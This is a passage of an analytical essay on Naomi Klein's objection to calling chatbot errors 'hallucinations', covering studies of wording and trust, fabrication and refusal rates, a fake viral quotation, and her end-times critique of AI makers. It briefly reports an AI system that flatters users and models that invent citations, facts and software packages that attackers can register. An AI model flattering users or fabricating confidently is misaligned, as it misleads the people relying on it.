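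Klein accuses chief executives and their fans, while LaCroix and colleagues also hold researchers and journalists responsible and ask them to choose plainer, more technical language. Plainer language would not resolve Klein's objection, which is to who owns the technology.

### One invented article, eight descriptions

Suppose a philosopher asks a chatbot for literature, gets a reference to one of Wyatt's nonexistent articles, and cites it. The descriptions below suggest different conclusions about what went wrong and who is to blame.

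| Description | Suggested cause | Suggested blame |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot hallucinated the article. | A disturbance in something that normally perceives correctly | Nobody, as with an illness |
| The chatbot confabulated it. | A gap in memory, filled without deceit | Nobody |
| The chatbot bullshitted. | Indifference to whether the article exists | The chatbot, or for Bergstrom and Ogbunu its designers |
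| The philosopher saw a mirage. | Text that looks like a real citation | Nobody, or the philosopher for not checking |
| The citation is AI misinformation. | None in particular | Whoever passed it on |
| The program had a glitch. | A brief fault in a working product | The manufacturer |
| The chatbot made a mistake. | A failed attempt to name a real article | The chatbot |
| The philosopher used a text generator to find literature, and the output included a title that matches no article. | A tool unsuited to the job | The philosopher, and whoever sold the tool for that job |

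The main political objection to the medical words is that using them leaves nobody to blame. The newsletter Untangled quotes Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1995 that the computer serves as a "stopgap" for the person who should be accountable, and says that "hallucination" now does the same. But it also warns that users often take too much of the blame for systems they barely control. The last description in the table, which follows Bender and Inie's advice, has this weakness because the first person it puts back into the sentence is the user.

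None of the eight mentions that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing, which is one of the best-supported causes of the errors. A sentence that included this would identify the people responsible, whether its verb was "hallucinate" or "output". Brookings applies this idea to legislation. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could state which contractor uses a face-matching algorithm, who trained it, and what thresholds it must meet. This seems more promising than searching for a better noun, because it forces the writer to find out who did what.

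### Does the wording change what people believe?

No experiment seems to have tested the word "hallucination" itself. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), by Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues, comes closest. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two health-diagnosis services, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one describing it in human-like terms and one in plain terms. Each of 954 participants saw one product from every pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, assigned at random, and said which they would trust more or expect to work better. If the wording made no difference, participants should choose the product described in human-like terms about half the time.

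Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the human-like versions. The exception, in the first of the two studies, was pitches that described products as knowing, believing or deciding. When participants chose for themselves as users, they picked the human-like version of these products in 363 of 642 choices, or 57%. Like these verbs, "hallucinate" credits a machine with an inner life. But it describes how a product fails, while the pitches advertised what products could do, so the word might well lower trust.

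In a later article, Bender and Inie state without qualification that human-like language promotes misplaced trust. They may be right, but their joint experiment supports this only for some combinations of words and products.

In another experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants who watched a video presenting language models as companions credited them with more developed thoughts and emotions than other participants did. Videos that presented the models as machines or tools changed people's attitudes but not their beliefs about the models' mental capacities. If single words work the same way, replacing "hallucination" with "error" might not make anyone see less of a mind in a chatbot.

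Stated trust may also be a poor predictor of behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a trial in which 2,610 people used an AI system that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Some saw no label, some a notice that it was an AI, and others one of two explicit warnings about its flattery. The explicit warnings lowered trust in its morals by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and trust in its performance by about a tenth, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. A full sentence of warning is a much stronger treatment than a change of noun, so replacing "hallucination" would probably have only small effects.

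None of these experiments measured blame, which matters most to Klein. Researchers could test it directly at little expense by showing people the same invented citation under each description in the table and asking who should pay for the damage.

### A diagnosis more than a replacement

Klein offers "glitch" and "algorithmic junk" as alternatives but, unlike the advocates of "bullshit" and "confabulation", does not defend them against hard cases. She keeps the word "hallucination" but applies it only to the people selling the technology. Others have also applied it to people, but Osler applies it to chatbot users and Untangled to all of us.

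Bergstrom and Ogbunu are closest to Klein on who is to blame, but better design could resolve their complaint. If designers took enough care over truth, a chatbot would no longer bullshit in their sense, and what to call its fabrications would matter much less. Klein's complaint would still apply, because a chatbot that never invented a citation could still belong to the same companies, learn from the same unpaid work and replace the same employees.

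## Klein's case against AI's makers since the essay, and how it has held up

Since 2023 Klein has said little about the word "hallucination" but a great deal about the people she applied it to. In April 2025, while Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was dismissing US federal workers, she discussed AI with the technology writer Paris Marx in *How AI is Draining our Real World* (2025). She said the plan, so far as there was one, seemed to be to replace those workers with chatbots. By 2026 governments had become as important to her argument as chief executives.

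### Tech, fossil fuels and the state

Klein (2026) makes this argument most fully in *Reframing Impact*, an interview series that the AI Now Institute and two partners published before an AI summit in India. She describes technology companies, fossil fuel companies and the state as a "three-legged stool" in which each now props up the others.

The technology companies are racing to build the largest models, so they all collect the same data and put up nearly identical data centers. Klein says customers won't cover the cost, because people love free chatbots but wouldn't pay the real price, and businesses aren't seeing the savings they expected. The companies therefore turn to governments, which she calls "marks" because they buy faulty products for fear of being left behind. Oil and gas producers had their own problem, since solar power had become cheaper than gas. Donald Trump could repeal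 climate rules but couldn't create new demand for fossil fuels, which in Klein's view AI did for him. She says Canada found less interest in Asia for its liquefied natural gas than it had hoped, and is now talking about building data centers to use the gas.

She concludes that nobody can make AI on this scale sustainable. But she sees good uses for AI in medical research, managing renewable energy and reviving endangered languages. She says these depend on "smaller, more curated, more cared-for data sets", and governments are cutting the research that produces them. She thinks the world can either move off fossil fuels or build a "parallel world covered in data centers in order to summon a digital god".

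Some of the evidence fits Klein's case. On 9 December 2025 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced a platform that gives its staff Google's Gemini. Klein went through the press release in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2026), a podcast episode with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute. She called such contracts a bailout for companies that had run out of consumer products. "Bailout" is a strange word for Google, though, since, as Bender remarked in the same conversation, the company had piles of money and chose to bet on AI.

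New York City looks more like a victim of the con Klein describes. Its official chatbot repeatedly gave out false and damaging information. In January 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani proposed scrapping it to help close a budget gap, which also shows that a government can change its mind. When Hanna brought up the story, Klein said she was adding it to her next book.

### Are fabrications becoming rarer?

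In her clearest recent statement about fabrications, on the same podcast, Klein said AI "isn't getting better when it comes to quote unquote 'hallucinations'". She also called the technology "glitchy" several times, which is close to one of the alternatives to "hallucination" she suggested in her essay.

Programming offers some support for her. Models that write code sometimes tell users to install a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who registers the invented name can then supply malicious code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected almost 40,000 responses from each of five models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, compared with 3.59% for the best model in an earlier study of 2024 models. The worst, GPT-5.4-mini, invented 5.02%, slightly less than the 2024 average of 5.2% for commercial models. Two of the five are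 their makers' smaller models, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better. The ranking also depends on the counting method. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly a third of the prompts, and it had the lowest rate, 2.15%, when the researchers counted responses instead of packages.

Refusals matter even more in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which asked models about facts too obscure for them to know. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time rather than declining. For the small versions of GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months later, the figure was 3% to 4%. They almost always declined instead, as Kalai and colleagues wanted tests to reward models for doing. Other companies' models varied widely. Claude models averaged 11%, while Google's smaller Gemma models ranged from 89% to 97%.

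OpenAI's models also improved on *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions that tend to provoke fabrications. The older o3 invented facts in more than 80% of its answers. GPT-5 had the best result of any model tested, but it still invented facts in 25%.

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that measures knowledge and guessing together. The firm rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero. In spring 2026 the model with the most right answers, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly. On a later leaderboard from the firm, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly but scored 46 overall, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered slightly fewer questions correctly but scored 54, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

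As a general claim, then, "isn't getting better" is false. It was already false when Klein said it in February 2026, because GPT-5 had come out the previous August, though the clearest measurements appeared later. She could safely have made the weaker claim that models are still unreliable. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, points out that a model can fabricate less often and still be unreliable, for example if it answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when the question is reworded.

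Klein was also too quick to dismiss the claim in the War Department's press release that connecting Gemini to Google's search engine "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". She called this "nonsense" and argued that if companies could do it, they would do it for everyone. But companies do connect ordinary chatbots to search engines, and a model that can look something up has less need to guess. The better objection is that the passage gave no figure for "dramatically".

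Klein's worry about what armies will do with AI does not depend on the trend in error rates. Most discussion of AI's errors, she said, has concerned mistakes with low stakes. A programmer who tries to install an invented package will often just get an error message, but someone may die if a commander acts on an invented target. She also fears what she calls a "permission structure", in which officers hand the reasoning to a machine and nobody is responsible for the result. Lower error rates could make this worse, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

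### The quotation Klein never said

None of these tests would have caught the fabrication that has affected Klein most directly. On Thursday 30 July 2026, Amy Goodman, host of the news program Democracy Now!, read out a viral quotation in which Klein seemed to answer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had supposedly said that his company was using AI to free humanity from menial labor, and Klein had supposedly replied that OpenAI took everything people had ever written, without consent, payment or credit, to build a system whose main use was to eliminate their jobs. She had supposedly also said of human creativity, "You are strip-mining it and selling it back at a markup".

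Neither of them had said any of this. The words came from a graphic that combined AI-generated text with an AI-generated picture of Klein and Altman. Democracy Now! learned this after the show and invited Klein on to correct the record. She said the graphic had fooled many of her closest friends and colleagues, and her too: "when I first saw it, I thought I had said it". She did not think it was malicious, and thought someone, or some program, had mixed things she really had said.

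Her mistake is easy to understand, because the false quotation makes the same accusation of theft as her 2023 essay. It sounded like Klein, much as a fabricated scientific reference looks like a real one. The resemblance also made it hard to check. Klein had used the phrase "theft tech", which she credits to Astra Taylor, so she searched for it to find what she had actually said. Google's Gemini pointed her to other AI systems as sources for the false version.

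Critics of AI have fallen for other fabrications like this. FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) reports that a book by Steven Rosenbaum about AI and reality attributed a made-up passage to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, in a chapter on AI lies. Unlike Klein, Swisher was certain that she "never said that". *How to breathe air when we’re drowning in big tech’s slop* (Joshi, 2026) discusses a fabricated quotation from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, that critics used against the industry. Joshi, who writes about climate, thinks such fakes help the companies by making concerns about AI's water use seem invented too. They could also make Klein's complaint about training data seem invented, though it doesn't need a false quotation to support it.

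Klein blames companies for creating "digital doppelgangers" of people and trying to profit from their identities. She had discussed the problem months earlier with Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, in a conversation that ZNetwork (2026) published in February. Whole YouTube channels show a fake Varoufakis commenting on the news, and he can't get them taken down. Klein wants the law to force companies to label AI-generated work. A label on the graphic might well have warned the staff of Democracy Now!, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who saw the words retyped without the picture. Journalists would also still need to ask where Klein had said it.

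### Utopia as an end-times story

In September 2026 Klein and Taylor, a filmmaker and activist, published *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*. The book expands an essay they wrote for the Guardian in 2025. Klein says they wanted it out before the US midterm elections in November so that movements could use it.

Klein and Astra Taylor describe an alliance of three groups that expect the present world to collapse. Taylor calls these groups "bunkers" in an interview with Irfan and Ferber, *Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor* (2026). Religious extremists welcome wars and disasters as signs that a messiah is coming. Ethnonationalists want to turn the nation into a fortress against migrants. The tech group looks forward to a superintelligent machine. Klein and Taylor say each group expects its own members to survive.

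On the podcast Computer Says Maybe in early 2026, Klein compared the AI makers' promises to the Book of Revelation, in which a great catastrophe kills many people and the chosen ones then live in a shining city. In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), she applied this comparison to Altman, who she said wants to cover the world with data centers and speed up the climate crisis because he believes utopia will follow. She also said that he describes himself as "summoning a digital god", but this is probably a paraphrase, since "digital god" was her own phrase in the AI Now interview seven months earlier.

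Klein's 2023 essay argued that utopian promises distracted the public from a theft. She now argues that they also make disaster look acceptable, because anyone who expects a golden city has less reason to prevent the fire that comes first. The new version deals better with an old difficulty, that Klein had called the promises both hallucinations and cover stories. A story can serve its teller's interests without being a lie, and on Computer Says Maybe she said that people revise their justifications as they go and that executives need to believe they are superior. She also said she didn't know whether they had all recognized the industry's earlier show of social conscience as a charade: "maybe some of them were and some of them weren't".

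Michigan Public (2026) reports that the journalist Karen Hao, too, found tech researchers describing their work in religious terms. In a New Statesman interview, translated into Turkish in Yeni Özgür Politika's *Faşizm, gücünü kaybettiğini düşünenlerin ittifakıdır* (2026), Klein said that she and Taylor saw the oligarchs' stories about AI becoming steadily more religious. Some of the makers' hopes come from science fiction instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy", referring to a fictional society in which robots do almost all the work and vastly intelligent machines run the spaceships. The Culture is a utopia, but Amodei argued that AI could speed up the spread of democracy and the rule of law, which is very different from welcoming Armageddon.

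The book's argument also risks treating opposite statements as evidence for the same thing. An executive's promise of paradise counts as the golden city, and his warning of extinction counts as the catastrophe before it. In *They will cause Armageddon unless we stop them* (Alvarez, 2026), Taylor lists executives' estimates of a 10% or 25% chance that AI destroys humanity among the signs of end times fascism. But people may also give such estimates because they want to prevent the outcome. The Intercept opened its own episode with a clip of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Someone who quits over a danger is not trying to hasten it. Klein could reply, with some force, that executives who give the same warning but keep building AI are different.

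Klein's comments about the future also contain a tension. In 2025 she told Democracy Now! that the fascists of the 1930s and 1940s at least "had a horizon", meaning a better world after the violence, whereas today's elites are betting against the future. But an AI utopia is also a horizon, even if Klein thinks it is a delusion. Her contrast fits people who buy bunkers better than people who expect machines to cure disease.

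### The promises against the record

The makers' best evidence so far comes from mathematics, where AI has proved major results. In announcing its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model has helped solve long-open problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. It is hard to keep describing technology that can do this as merely glitchy.

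Similar models can prove theorems even though they invent citations, because mathematicians and proof-checking programs can inspect every step of a proof. A system can therefore make many wrong attempts and keep the one that works. Few of the utopian promises involve problems whose solutions can be checked this way. No program can confirm that a plan to end poverty will succeed, and, as Klein argued in 2023, a government might ignore a good plan anyway.

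The proofs do weaken her more recent claim about small systems. OpenAI credits Astra partly to "big bets" on pretraining, so at least one valuable use of AI has come from the kind of company and model she considers wasteful. Her claim may still be right for the uses she named. A program that forecasts a wind farm's output probably doesn't need to be trained on most of the internet.

On climate, AI's harms are easier to see than its benefits. bianet's *Larry Lohmann*, an interview with a critic of AI, cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centers could double their electricity use by 2030. The effect on emissions depends on where the electricity comes from and who would otherwise have used it. Bender and Hanna gave Klein two examples. In one, demand from data centers kept open an old, dirty power plant that was about to retire. In the other, Amazon outbid a utility for a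 large solar farm in Oregon. Amazon can say that its data centers run on solar power, but the utility then has to find power elsewhere. Emissions still rise if the utility burns gas, but they may not if it builds another solar farm.

Altman defended the industry at the Indian summit in February 2026, after a reporter asked about the natural resources AI consumes. RealClearBooks' *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) recounts that he called the criticism "unfair". He granted that chatbots need a lot of power, then pointed to all the resources humans have needed over their evolutionary history. The comparison is poor because people will go on eating whether or not anyone builds a data center, so the data center's consumption comes on top of theirs.

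A stronger defense is that AI could reduce emissions outside the data centers. Suppose data centers caused 1% of the world's emissions, and AI helped cut the other 99% by 2% through better power grids, batteries and factories. The savings would be about twice the data centers' emissions. Klein accepts that AI could help in some of these ways, so she can't dismiss the argument as a fantasy. But the data centers are using electricity now, while the savings depend on companies and governments adopting the improvements, and on nobody using AI to find more oil. The defense also covers only the systems that produce the savings, so it would not justify five companies building the same chatbot.

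Klein says that AI is too unreliable to sell, yet the publisher's description of her book calls AI "job-consuming". Both can be true if managers replace competent workers with unreliable AI. In 2025 she feared this would happen in US federal agencies, and she says it is happening in Britain's health service. But the more reliable AI becomes, the more jobs it can do well and the more her warning about lost wages matters, so her case would lose little if she dropped the claim that AI isn't improving.

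In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (October 2026), Klein described AI as the last stage of fifty years of hollowing out public services, "the outsourcing of thinking, of intelligence itself". Taylor warned that the companies were financing much of their construction with "circular" debt, which could cause a crash like that of 2008. She and Klein want to use such a crash to demand better public services, as reformers did during the Great Depression. A crash would be good evidence that investors had believed promises they should have doubted, but it would not show that the technology was useless, since railways and the internet both outlasted the bubbles that financed them.
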